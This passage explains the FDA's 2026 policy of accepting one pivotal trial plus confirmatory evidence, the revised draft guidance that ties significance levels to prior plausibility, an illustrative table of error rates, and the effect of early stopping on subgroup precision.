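The FDA has reduced the number of trials it expects. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced in February 2026 that one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. The confirmatory evidence can come from related diseases, similar drugs, animal models or knowledge of how the drug works. The law had allowed this since 1997, so Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* describes the announcement as a change of policy, not statute. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

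In June the FDA put the policy into a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, with comments due by 22 September. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) highlights a passage in which the FDA now says that the right significance level depends on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug would work. A one-sided p-value above 0.025 may be acceptable when other evidence is strong, and 0.025 may be too lenient when the drug was unlikely to work.

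The earlier example of 1,000 candidate drugs shows how far the level might move. Suppose the regulator wants no more than one approved drug in ten to be useless, and every trial has 90% power:

| Share of candidate drugs that work | Type I error rate | z needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.56 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

A rule like this uses a prior even if the trial's analysis is entirely frequentist. The FDA has not published figures of this kind, and Arnold & Porter suggest that companies ask the agency for examples of when it would accept a looser or stricter level. The EMA, by contrast, has long advised that when an application has a single pivotal trial, the result should usually be considerably stronger than the conventional significance level requires.

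The new policy also gives sponsors a reason not to stop too soon. Because a single trial must provide most of the evidence, the FDA expects it to represent American patients, have thorough follow-up and show consistent results across important subgroups. If a trial stops at 156 participants, a subgroup with a quarter of them has only 39 people. The standard error of the drug's estimated effect in that subgroup is 4.8 mmHg, almost as large as the 5 mmHg benefit the trial was meant to detect.
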